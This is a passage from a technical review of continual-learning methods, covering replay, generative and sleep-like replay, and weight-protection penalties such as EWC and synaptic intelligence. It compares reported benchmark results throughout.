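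Most replay buffers, including DQN's, only supply training data, whereas the hippocampus is also used for recall. iCaRL also uses its stored examples to classify new images, by comparing each image's features with the average features of the stored examples. In Buzzega and colleagues' tests, it beat plain replay with 200 stored images but fell 27 points behind with 5,120. The two methods differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of using stored examples for classification.

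Hayes and colleagues found no deep-learning work on replaying only part of an experience, which may help brains combine memories that share elements. They also found that engineers ignored REM sleep and that most methods replay novel and familiar material in the same way.

### When replay should stop

In all the methods described so far, the network keeps training on an example for as long as the buffer holds it. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that this would be a mistake for a brain. They set out to explain why only some hippocampal memories ever consolidate in the neocortex. They propose that experience mixes patterns that will hold in future with accidents that won't, so a neocortex trained on every detail would overfit. On their theory, a memory should consolidate only as far as this improves generalisation,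 and the rest should stay in the hippocampus, where the animal can still recall it.

A simplified calculation shows why the best amount may be partial. Suppose a memory is the sum of a predictable part, with variance *S*, and an unrelated accident, with variance *N*, both averaging zero. The neocortex starts at zero and moves a fraction *g* of the way to the memory. Its expected squared error about the predictable part is

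(1 − *g*)² · *S* + *g*² · *N*

which is smallest when *g* = *S*/(*S* + *N*). If the two variances are both 1, the error is 1 with no consolidation, 1 with complete consolidation, and 0.5 at the halfway point. With no accidents the neocortex should copy the memory fully, and with nothing predictable it should copy none of it.

Early stopping, long used in machine learning, is a simple version of this rule. It ends training when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. The ten-image experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues supports the premise, since replay alone lowered accuracy from 85% to 40%. But neither tests the new part of the theory, which is to decide how far to consolidate each memory and keep the remainder in a separate store.

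CLS-ER and DualNet don't test Sun and colleagues' criterion either. Neither has a rule for when to stop replaying an example that no longer helps, and neither uses its buffer to answer questions, so the user would lose any detail the network failed to learn. *EVAF* (2026) comes closer because it selects which experiences to write into a language model's weights, but its selection rule is different, so its success would not show that the criterion works. A direct test would need a system that can answer from its store as well as its weights, and a comparison with ordinary early stopping on the same examples.

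## Replay without stored data: generated examples and sleep-like activity

A replay buffer requires permission to keep old data and room to store it. A hospital may have to delete patients' scans when a study ends, and a small device may have no space for old images. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) argue in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* that a buffer of exact copies is also a poor model of biological memory.

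A trained network still holds information about its old data after the data are deleted. Researchers have tried to recover this information by giving the network random inputs, training a second network to imitate the data, and running the network on noise in a sleep-like state.

### Random inputs and recorded answers

Anthony Robins proposed the simplest method, pseudorehearsal, in 1995. Before the network learns anything new, the program gives it random inputs and records its outputs, then mixes these input-output pairs with the new examples during training. The pairs contain no real data, but they sample the function the network computes, so training on them should preserve some of the network's old behaviour.

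How well this works depends on which random inputs are drawn. The two-weight network described earlier had learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5, and then had to learn to output 0 for (1, 0). Suppose the random input is (0, 1), for which the old network outputs 0.5. Training on this pair along with the new fact moves *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ at 0.5, so the network outputs 0.5 for (1, 1), the same as without rehearsal. If the random input is instead (1, 1), with the recorded output 1, training raises *w*₂ to 1 and the network gives the correct output for both (1, 1) and (1, 0).

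Random inputs can be close enough to the real ones when the data are simple binary patterns, but a random 28-by-28 image almost never looks like a digit. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) tried noise images with recorded answers on handwritten digits and found that this did not reduce forgetting.

Robins proposed pseudorehearsal as a remedy for forgetting in artificial networks, and a year later argued that it does the same job for a neural network as sleep does for the brain. Robins and Simon McCallum later compared this account with the rival idea that sleep removes unwanted memories from a Hopfield network.

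### Training a generator to imitate old data

Shin and colleagues replaced the noise with imitations of the old data. They cite an experiment in which researchers stimulated cells in the hippocampus and created a memory of something that had never happened. This suggested to them that the hippocampus is more like a generator than a buffer. Their method, deep generative replay, works as follows:

1. Train two networks on the first task: a solver, which classifies images, and a generator, which learns to produce images like those in the training data.
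2. When a new task arrives, keep a frozen copy of each. The old generator produces images and the old solver labels them.
3. Train the solver on a mixture of new and generated examples.
4. Train the generator on the same mixture of images, so that it can imitate both old and new data next time.
5. Delete the real data and wait for the next task.

The solver minimises

*r* · *L*(new) + (1 − *r*) · *L*(generated)

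where *r* sets the importance of the new task. If the generator were perfect, this would be equivalent to training on all the real data together.

Shin and colleagues also ran a version that replayed real old images with the old solver's labels, to measure how far the generator fell short. Replaying generated images worked nearly as well as replaying real ones when the network learned MNIST digits two at a time, and no worse when it learned MNIST and then photographs of house numbers. Performance fell somewhat when the network learned the house numbers a few classes at a time, which Shin and colleagues attribute to the quality of the generator.

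### Copies of copies

The generator sees each task's real data only once. By the tenth task, it has relearned the first task's images nine times from its own earlier output. If each round lost 5% of their variety, 63% would remain after nine rounds and 8% after 49. Wrong labels can accumulate in the same way, because each solver learns from the answers of the one before. (A language model that trains on text it wrote itself runs a similar risk.)

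When the images are easy and the rounds are few, repeated training on generated examples may lower accuracy only slightly. Shin and colleagues trained five solvers in sequence on MNIST, the first on real data and each later one on its predecessor's output. The first solver reached 98.8% accuracy and the fifth reached 98.6%.

Van de Ven and colleagues tested a much longer series of 100 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of the digits in a different way. For the first ten tasks, plain generative replay beat synaptic intelligence (SI), a method that slows changes to important weights. After about 15 tasks, the performance of generative replay declined rapidly.

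A generator also has to learn more than a classifier. A classifier can tell cats from dogs using only the features that distinguish them, but a generator of realistic photographs also has to model fur, lighting and backgrounds. Critics therefore object that generative replay merely moves the forgetting problem into the generator.

For simple images, though, the generator doesn't have to be good. When Van de Ven and colleagues shrank theirs to ten units per hidden layer, it produced poor digits, but accuracy fell only moderately. Replaying just one generated digit with every 128 new ones still beat every method they tested that used no replay. This worked only because the network kept its old weights. When they reset the weights before each task, the network had to relearn the old digits from the generated ones, and a few poor examples were no longer enough.

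### Generating features instead of pictures

Plain generative replay failed on CIFAR-100, so van de Ven and colleagues made five changes, which together make up brain-inspired replay. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers (100 in this case) and reconstruct the input from that list. Training keeps these lists close to a known probability distribution, so the generator can later turn a list drawn at random from that distribution into a new example.

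- **Replay through feedback** merges the generator with the classifier. The network classifies in the forward direction and generates through a set of backward connections. This reflects the position of the hippocampus at the top of the cortex's processing hierarchy.
- **Conditional replay** gives each class its own distribution of lists, so the program can choose which class to generate, much as people can choose what to recall.
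- **Gating** switches off a different random set of units for each class during generation, because brains process information differently depending on context.
- **Internal replay** generates the features in a middle layer instead of pixels, much like the compressed memories described earlier.
- **Distillation** labels each generated example with the old network's probabilities for all classes instead of its single best guess. This change came from machine learning.

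To replay a class, the program draws 100 numbers from that class's distribution, switches off the units assigned to the class, and runs the backward connections as far as the middle layer. The old network labels the resulting features, and the new network trains on the labeled features.

Internal replay works only if the layers below stay nearly the same, because otherwise old features would no longer match what those layers produce. Van de Ven and colleagues trained five lower layers on CIFAR-10, which has different classes from the test images, and then froze them. They gave the competing methods the same pretrained layers, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on images unlike those in the pretraining data.

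### Which of the five changes mattered

Van de Ven and colleagues tested each change by adding it alone to plain generative replay and by removing it from the complete method. For class-incremental learning on CIFAR-100, internal replay had the largest effect in both tests. No single change matched the complete method, and the gain from all five together exceeded the sum of their separate gains. Conditional replay and gating in particular depended on the other changes.

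Removing any of the changes clearly lowered accuracy, except for replay through feedback, which mainly removes the need for a separate generator. When the method also used SI, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 34.4% with feedback and 33.4% without it. On the 100 scrambled-digit tasks, accuracy was 90.4% with feedback and 89.2% without it, compared with about 82% for SI alone. The digit network had no pretrained lower layers and did not use internal replay, so the other changes account for its improvement.

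The change based most directly on brain anatomy therefore added the least accuracy, while distillation, which has no biological motivation, was necessary. Internal replay's success also has an engineering explanation. In this network, the generator produces about 1,000 features instead of the 3,072 numbers in each colour image, and the frozen layers have already removed much of the irrelevant detail.

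Kim (2025), in *Teaching AI to Remember*, found that internal replay reduced forgetting on CIFAR-100 but also lowered accuracy on each task just after the network had learned it. Adding SI reduced forgetting much further but lowered that initial accuracy again, so the version with both forgot least and learned new tasks worst. Kim also suggests that internal replay makes the network's representations of different classes overlap more. But the overlap was high in every version, with or without internal replay, so the experiment provides little evidence that internal replay is the cause.

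### Sleep Replay Consolidation

Generative replay still trains the network on labelled examples. In 2022, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, tried something closer to sleep, with no examples or labels. After the network learns each task in the ordinary way, Sleep Replay Consolidation (SRC) does the following:

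1. It converts the units to simple spiking ones, which output 1 when their accumulated input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. It also rescales the weights so that activity spreads through all the layers.
2. It switches input pixels on and off at random. Pixels that were brighter on average in past training come on more often.
3. Whenever a unit fires, a Hebbian rule strengthens its connections from units that were also active and weakens its connections from silent ones. If the unit does not fire, its incoming connections stay the same.
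4. After many such steps, it reverses the rescaling and restores the original units.

The only record of old data is the average brightness of each pixel, which takes no more space however many tasks the network learns.

Tadros and colleagues tested SRC on small networks. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the networks had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. For CIFAR-10, they had hidden layers of 1,028 and 256 units, on top of frozen layers pretrained on other photographs. Each dataset has ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training images, and the classes arrived two at a time. These are the class-incremental accuracies:

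| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 20.4% | 21.4% | 18.5% |
| SRC | 48.5% | 41.7% | 44.6% |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 77.0% | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| Replay of 0.75% of old images | 79.9% | 55.2% | 39.4% |
| The same replay, plus SRC | 86.5% | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| Joint training | 98.0% | 87.9% | 72.4% |

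A period of noise more than doubled the accuracy of sequential training on all three datasets, which means that a network that seems to have forgotten a task still holds usable information about it. But orthogonal weight modification, which confines updates to directions that old tasks did not use, did much better on two of the datasets, also without storing images.

On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs that the network learned in two halves, SRC raised accuracy on the first half from 5% to 63% but lowered it on the second from 95% to 45%. Average accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%.

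It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from replay. Tadros and colleagues analysed a tiny network that learned four black-and-white patterns. The output units for the old patterns never fired during the sleep phase, so their incoming connections did not change. The network recovered because sleep weakened misleading connections to the output units for the new patterns. This resembles the scaling-down of synapses described earlier more than the replay of an old memory.

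In a larger network, units that responded to learned digits fired more during sleep than randomly chosen units, even when the input was noise. Sleep also increased the input to old-task units in the second hidden layer. This is some evidence of reactivation, but the test is much looser than the one for replay in rats. A useful control would skip the sleep phase and scale down the output weights for the newest classes. If that recovered as much accuracy, the noise and the Hebbian rule would be unnecessary.

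SRC is also hard to tune without the old data. Tadros and colleagues chose its firing thresholds and scaling factors with an automated search that maximised accuracy on the training set. A user who has deleted the old examples could not run such a search on them, and would have to use settings from another dataset, which might not carry over.

### Sleep in spiking networks

Related studies use spiking networks throughout, mainly to explain how sleep might protect memories in animals. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (Gonzalez, Sokolov and colleagues, 2019) simulated the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. Training the network on a new memory damaged an older, overlapping one. Simulated non-REM sleep right after this training made the network replay both memories.

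Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, trained a simulated forager to eat some patterns of food particles and avoid others. Its network saw a 7-by-7 patch of the surroundings and chose among directions with nine output units. The score is the share of the patterns it ate that were good ones, so random movement gives about 0.5. Two tasks used different patterns:

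| Training after task 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 2 only | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Task 2 alternating with task 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Task 2 alternating with sleep | 0.70 | 0.68 |

To simulate sleep, Golden and colleagues silenced the network's input and stimulated its hidden units with noise. Sleep preserved performance on the first task about as well as further practice did, and the differences between the two were within the variation across ten runs.

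The strength of the noise each unit received depended on how often that unit had fired in earlier training, so the noise itself might have taught the network the task. To check, Golden and colleagues took a network that had never learned task 2 and gave it noise based on the firing rates of a network that had. The first network's score on task 2 did not improve.

Golden and colleagues explain that sleep can't restore an old task if training on the new one goes on too long, because sleep strengthens only the connections that are still strong enough to drive activity. SRC applies sleep only after the network has finished each task, so shorter sleeps during training would be worth testing.

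### Wake-sleep is a different idea

The wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published in 1995, also has a sleep phase, but it uses both phases to learn one set of data rather than to protect an old task from a new one. It trains a network with two sets of connections: upward ones that infer what caused an input, and downward ones that generate inputs from causes. In the wake phase, the upward connections process real data, and the algorithm trains the downward ones to reconstruct the activity in each layer. In the sleep phase, the downward connections generate imaginary data, and the algorithm trains the upward ones to recover the causes that produced them.

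### Methods that still store something

Some recent work described in terms of generation or sleep still depends on stored data. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (Jun, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025) combines a variational autoencoder, which represents the neocortex, with an associative memory, which represents the hippocampus. After training on the first pair of MNIST digits, the program compresses 5% of the images, about 600, to 48 numbers each and stores them in the associative memory. To replay them, it feeds random noise into that memory, lets it settle on a pattern and uses the autoencoder to turn the pattern into an image.

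The associative memory is a compressed replay buffer, although Jun and colleagues describe their method as working without a stored one. They even set the memory to recall individual items rather than blends. A good control would pick compressed images at random from a list, to test whether the associative memory adds anything.

Their model scored 89.7%, compared with 67.8% without replay and 95.6% for joint training. These scores aren't comparable with ordinary MNIST results because the model only reconstructs images. A separate classifier, trained on all ten digits together, checks whether each reconstruction still looks like the right digit.

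Jun and colleagues also measured two functions from CLS theory. The associative memory kept images of the same digit further apart (pattern separation), while the autoencoder was better at restoring images with the centre blacked out (pattern completion). They take this as support for the theory. But in the version of CLS described earlier, the hippocampus performs both functions, so a model in which the neocortex performs completion matches it only in part.

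The larger tests also use buffers. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) trains a classifier on features from pretrained networks, using 1,000 ImageNet classes in 50 groups. Its "sleep" consists of replaying a full buffer of old examples. With one pretrained network, accuracy on the five oldest groups was 25.9% without sleep, 77.2% with it and 78.5% with joint training. With another, sleep raised it from 65.8% to 83.5%, compared with 84.4% for joint training. These results are therefore evidence for ordinary stored replay at a fairly large scale.

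*Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) tests whether replay needs a separate sleep phase. With 1,000 stored MNIST digits, a network that replayed some of them alongside every new batch scored 91.6%, while the best network that replayed them only in an offline "night" scored 88.5%. Adding a night to the continuous replay raised its score to 92.4%. The continuous method matched DER++, an engineering method that stores the network's earlier outputs with each image, but scored 1.5 points lower when both ran under the same protocol.

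*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) avoids storing old examples. After each task, its "sleep" step reads that task's data once more and records the main directions in which the inputs to each group of connections varied. Later training takes smaller steps along those directions. The method keeps a summary of the old data but replays nothing, so it is closer to methods that protect important connections than to replay.

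### Comparing with a small buffer at equal cost

The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues tests generative methods and stored replay with similar networks and training. These are class-incremental scores, with 100 images per class for the methods that use a buffer:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| Deep generative replay | 90.4% | 9.7% |
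| Brain-inspired replay | 94.4% | 25.8% |
| Separate generator for each class | 93.8% | 46.8% |
| Plain stored replay | 88.8% | 37.6% |
| iCaRL | 92.5% | 37.8% |

On MNIST, brain-inspired replay beat plain stored replay by nearly six points but used more memory. Judging by the layer sizes, its generator adds roughly 600,000 weights, or 2.4 megabytes. That much memory could hold about 3,000 uncompressed digit images, while the stored-replay buffer held only 1,000.

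On CIFAR-100, brain-inspired replay and stored replay used similar amounts of memory. The generator adds roughly 6.7 million weights, or 27 megabytes, and the 10,000 stored images take up 31 megabytes. Stored replay scored almost 12 points higher and had no generator to train. Brain-inspired replay only tied with learning without forgetting, which also has no generator and trains the network to keep giving its old answers on the new images. Better tuning might help, since according to the 2022 study, giving replayed examples less weight improved several replay methods on CIFAR-100 but made them worse on MNIST. Adding SI also helps, but the combination reached 34.4% in the 2020 tests, still below stored replay.

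SRC needs almost no storage, but storing a few images can work just as well. In Tadros and colleagues' tests, iCaRL scored 53.4% on MNIST with only 50 stored images, compared with 48.5% for SRC. Those images take up 39 kilobytes, while the network's weights take up nearly 10 megabytes. On CIFAR-10, SRC's 44.6% falls between iCaRL's scores with 100 images (43.2%) and 200 (49.1%). SRC looks more useful when combined with a small buffer. Adding it to iCaRL raised the MNIST score from 65.5% to 78.1% with 100 stored images, but made no real difference with 2,000. SRC's sleep phase also takes about as much computation as training on another task, so a fair test would give iCaRL the same extra training time.

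One method without stored data clearly beat the buffer on CIFAR-100, and it doesn't use replay. It trains a small generator for each class on features from the frozen layers and then leaves that generator unchanged, so new classes can't overwrite old ones. To classify an image, it picks the class whose generator gives the image the highest likelihood. It is similar in total size to generative replay, but it is slow to use. For each CIFAR-100 image they classified, Van de Ven and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples per class, or a million in total.

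Stored replay is therefore the better starting point for anyone who may keep even a few images per class. If the old data must be deleted and slow classification is acceptable, separate generators trained on pretrained features are worth trying before generative replay. Deleting the images may not resolve a privacy concern, however, because a generator that imitates faces or medical scans well might also reproduce a recognisable one. Its output needs checking before the generator replaces the data.

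## Protecting important connections from change

Replay is one way to preserve old knowledge. Another is to limit how much new training can change the weights that earlier tasks depend on. This idea is borrowed from synaptic consolidation, in which individual synapses become more stable.

The evidence from animals is fairly direct. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how learning a skill enlarges some of a mouse's dendritic spines, the small bumps on neurons where most excitatory synapses form. The enlarged spines persist while the mouse learns other tasks, and the mouse still has the skill months later. When experimenters selectively erased such spines, the mouse lost the skill.

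### Synapses with several timescales

A synapse that changes easily learns quickly but soon loses what it stored. If each new memory overwrites a random half of a network's synapses, only about one in a million of the synapses that held the first memory is untouched after 20 more memories. If each memory overwrites just 1%, 82% of the first memory's synapses survive, but that memory was faint from the start because it changed so few synapses.

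In 2005 Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed the cascade model, in which each synapse is either weak or strong but also has a hidden level. At the top level, a single event can easily switch the synapse's strength. Events that favour its current strength push it to deeper levels, where switching is harder. If each level halves the chance of switching, a synapse four levels below the top is one-sixteenth as likely to switch. This lets the synapses near the top pick up new memories quickly while deeper ones keep old memories.

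In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) gave each synapse a chain of internal variables, ordered from fast to slow. The chain works like a row of connected beakers, each wider than the last and joined to it by a narrower tube. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. Experience adds or removes liquid there, and the change slowly spreads down the row. Liquid also flows back, so after a brief disturbance the strength drifts towards its older value.

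In this model, the number of memories a network can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses, whereas in earlier models it grew with the square root of that number. With 100 times as many synapses, an earlier model could hold ten times as many memories, and this one nearly 100 times as many. The model can also explain spacing effects, in which practice spread over time leaves a more lasting memory.

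According to *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021), such complexity matters when synapses can change only with limited precision, as biological ones do. The weights of artificial networks usually have much finer precision, so the capacity result is a weak reason to build these chains into them. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the simpler idea of giving each weight its own resistance to change.

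### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick's team called their method elastic weight consolidation (EWC) because it acts like springs that pull each weight back towards its old value. The springs are stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If a network learns an old task and then a new one, the probability of a set of weights *w* given both datasets satisfies

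log *p*(*w* | old, new) = log *p*(new | *w*) + log *p*(*w* | old) + constant

The first term on the right is the ordinary training error on the new data with its sign reversed. The second contains everything the old data imply about the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it. After training on the old task, the weights *w*\* are at or near a minimum of the old error. The slope there is zero, so the error rises roughly with the square of the distance a weight moves, and faster where the error surface curves more sharply. EWC therefore minimises

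*L*(new) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · *F*ᵢ · (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts and *F*ᵢ, the importance of weight *i*, is an estimate of the curvature. *F*ᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average over old examples of the squared gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to an answer. Once a program has computed these averages, it can delete the old data.

With λ = 1, moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of 5 if its importance is 10, and 0.05 if its importance is 0.1. Suppose the new task's error has a curvature of 1 and is lowest when each weight moves by 1. Minimizing the error plus the penalty then moves the important weight by only 0.09 and the unimportant one by 0.91.

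EWC saves memory by scoring each weight separately, but this can make it miss a solution that works for both tasks. The two-weight network described earlier had learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5, and then had to output 0 for (1, 0). Both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, EWC moves *w*₁ to 0.25 and leaves *w*₂ at 0.5, so the outputs are 0.75 and 0.25, each wrong by 0.25. Setting *w*₁ to 0 and *w*₂ to 1 would answer both correctly, but EWC penalises any change in *w*₂, even one that would cancel the effect of a change in *w*₁. Training would find this solution if the penalty included pairs of weights, but a network with a million weights has about half a trillion pairs to store.

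### The original tests

Kirkpatrick and his co-workers first trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, using a different fixed shuffle for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. A penalty that held all weights equally preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the second. The equal penalty differs from EWC only in leaving out the importance of each weight, so the comparison shows that the importances matter. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on such tasks and slightly slows new learning.

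The second test used sets of ten Atari games, which a DQN-style agent played in turn, returning to each several times. Scores for each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. Adding EWC let the agent learn several games, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have.

In addition to EWC, the Atari agent used a replay buffer for each game, some game-specific parameters, and a separate model to recognise which game it was playing. The result shows what EWC added to that system, but not that EWC could replace replay.

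Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC's importance estimates by adding noise to a trained agent's weights. Noise concentrated on the weights estimated to be unimportant did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to weights estimated to have no effect still lowered the agent's score, so EWC treats some weights as safer to change than they are.

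### Synaptic intelligence

EWC measures importance at the end of a task, in a separate pass through the data. Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, introduced, measures it throughout training. At each step, a weight's contribution to reducing the error is approximately its gradient times its change, with the sign reversed. SI adds these contributions up and calculates

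importance = total contribution / (net distance moved² + ξ)

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ξ, a weight that reduced the error by 0.2 while moving 0.5 has an importance of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. A weight that had to move 2 to achieve the same reduction has an importance of only 0.05. SI then applies the same kind of squared penalty as EWC.

On ten shuffled-digit tasks, the two methods performed about equally well. SI needs no extra pass through the data, but the randomness of ordinary training usually makes it overestimate how important connections are.

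Zenke and colleagues describe each weight as a synapse that stores its current value, its old value and its importance. They do not claim that biological synapses work this way. The resemblance to Benna and Fusi's model is loose, because SI updates the old value and the penalty only when a task ends, whereas the biological model does not need task boundaries.

### Problems with the penalty

Kirkpatrick's team derived EWC for two tasks and suggested adding another penalty for each later task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts early tasks more than once. Suppose a network has one weight, and the error is lowest at 0 for the first task and at 1 for the second, with a curvature of 1 for both. After the second task, EWC with λ = 1 correctly sets the weight to 0.5. For the third task, it adds a penalty centred on 0.5 but keeps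 the one centred on 0. Together they pull the weight towards 0.25, although 0.5 already took the first task into account.

Huszár's correction keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, and adds up the importances from all earlier tasks, so its storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The EWC team replied in 2018 that the original penalty was "empirically valid", which defends its performance but not its derivation. Huszár had already pointed out that tuning λ separately for each task could hide the bias.

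A second problem is that many programs compute the importances from the correct labels, so an example the network already classifies well has a small gradient and hardly counts. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 99% instead of 90%, the example's contribution falls by a factor of about 100. In the two-weight network, which answered its only old example perfectly, this method would make both importances zero, so EWC would protect neither weight.

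*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that mislabelled examples can dominate the estimates elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes of each connection's importance. In a small test with 5% of the labels flipped, those examples supplied 78% of the total importance. Rescaling each example's contribution reduced their share to 5%. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic pictures of everyday objects, this change raised accuracy by 2.0 points over ordinary EWC in a test with settings chosen in advance. It made no clear difference on a set of language tasks.

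*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies the same weakness, proposes a different fix, and reports that this fix consistently beats EWC. In Wiest's tests, however, the fix scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, below ordinary EWC's 59.8%, although it did much better on an image-segmentation task.

### Where protection fails

Both original tests avoided the hardest kind of continual learning. Every shuffled-digit task contained all ten digits, so the network never had to separate classes that it had met in different tasks, and the Atari agent could work out which game it was playing. Van de Ven and colleagues tested EWC and SI in all three settings described earlier, alongside plain replay of 100 stored images per class:

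| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| SI | 99.2% | 66.9% | 21.2% | 74.8% | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
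| Plain replay | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |

EWC and SI do about as well as replay when the network is given the task's identity, but in class-incremental learning they barely improve on having no protection. McCaffary cites an earlier study, from 2018, in which EWC also failed at class-incremental learning.

Learning without forgetting, an engineering method that also stores no old examples, scored higher in every column than both EWC and SI, which are modelled on synapses. Even with task labels, EWC and SI scored slightly below the separate small networks described earlier.

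### Why a penalty cannot compare classes

Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1, and then 2 from 3. After the second task, it sees a picture of a 1 and gives a score of 5 to "1", −2 to "0" and 8 to "2". The penalty has worked if the score for "1" is still above the score for "0". Given a task label, the network compares only those two scores and answers correctly, but without one it answers "2", which has the highest score.

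The second task's training data doesn't reveal the mistake, because every picture is a 2 or a 3. The network can even reduce its error by raising the scores for "2" and "3" on all pictures. If the batch included one stored picture of a 1, the wrong answer would produce a large error, and training would lower the score for "2" on similar pictures.

A stronger penalty does not solve this, because it only keeps the weights closer to their old values, and the network still has to learn what distinguishes a 1 from a 2. Van de Ven's team suggest that learning this may require either replay or a method that builds a separate template for each class and compares them when classifying an image.

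EWC may have this limit because it only approximates *p*(*w* | old). By Bayes' rule, an exact record of that distribution would be as good as keeping the old data. EWC uses a simple bowl-shaped approximation around the old weights, which describes how small changes affect the old task, but learning new classes may require large changes.

### Low-rank updates to pretrained models

Applying EWC to a large pretrained model takes a lot of memory because it requires storing a copy of the old weights and an importance value for each weight, in addition to the model being trained. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a change to it, *AB*, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

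*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines LoRA with EWC, using Huszár's single penalty. The method measures the importance of each weight in the full matrix, penalises LoRA's change to that matrix, *AB*, and merges the change into the model after each task. Penalising *A* and *B* separately works less well, because the effect of a change in one depends on the other. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 83.0% with no penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties and 87.9% with the penalty on *AB*.

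These are class-incremental results for a large image model, with the best of four other LoRA-based methods for comparison:

| Dataset | Plain LoRA | LoRA with EWC | Best rival | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| DomainNet | 69.8% | 73.5% | 71.3% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9% | 72.9% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 40.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 65.0% |

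EWC clearly helps here, although it nearly failed in van de Ven's class-incremental tests. The difference is likely due to this model's pretraining on a huge collection of photographs. Even plain LoRA scored 83.0% on CIFAR-100, so the model probably had features that distinguish most of the classes before the first task, and the penalty mainly had to preserve them.

The comparison leaves out replay. EWC raised memory use during training from about 18 to 24 gigabytes, while storing all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images for replay would take only about 154 megabytes. Saving memory is therefore a poor reason to choose EWC over replay in this test, though EWC would make sense if keeping the images were prohibited.

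Zheng and colleagues report smaller advantages over other low-rank methods on sequences of text-classification tasks. Their method scored 76.4% against 75.0% with the language model T5-large, and 63.1% against 60.3% with a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They give no score for plain LoRA on these tasks, so it is unclear how much the penalty itself contributes.

### Protecting a language model's existing abilities

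Developers who adapt a language model often want to preserve its general abilities rather than its performance on a list of earlier tasks. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained all the weights of a two-billion-parameter model on Lithuanian web text. They lacked the model's original training data, so they estimated each weight's importance from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

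Without EWC, the model lost much of its accuracy and its ability to solve school mathematics problems. With a suitable λ, it kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved on five of the seven in Lithuanian. Values of λ above about 10¹¹ left the model almost unchanged. One of the seven benchmarks was MMLU itself, which makes that result less convincing, and the study did not compare EWC with replay or any other method.

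EWC can improve only slightly on plain sequential training. In the broader of Wiest's two evaluations, a three-billion-parameter language model that learned several tasks in sequence scored 57.6% with plain training and 59.7% with ordinary EWC.

A more drastic form of protection is to freeze most of the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a language model with a built-in table of a million trainable memory slots. The model reads only a few slots for each token. For each batch, the program finds the slots that the model uses heavily for the new text but seldom for ordinary pretraining text, and updates only the top 500.

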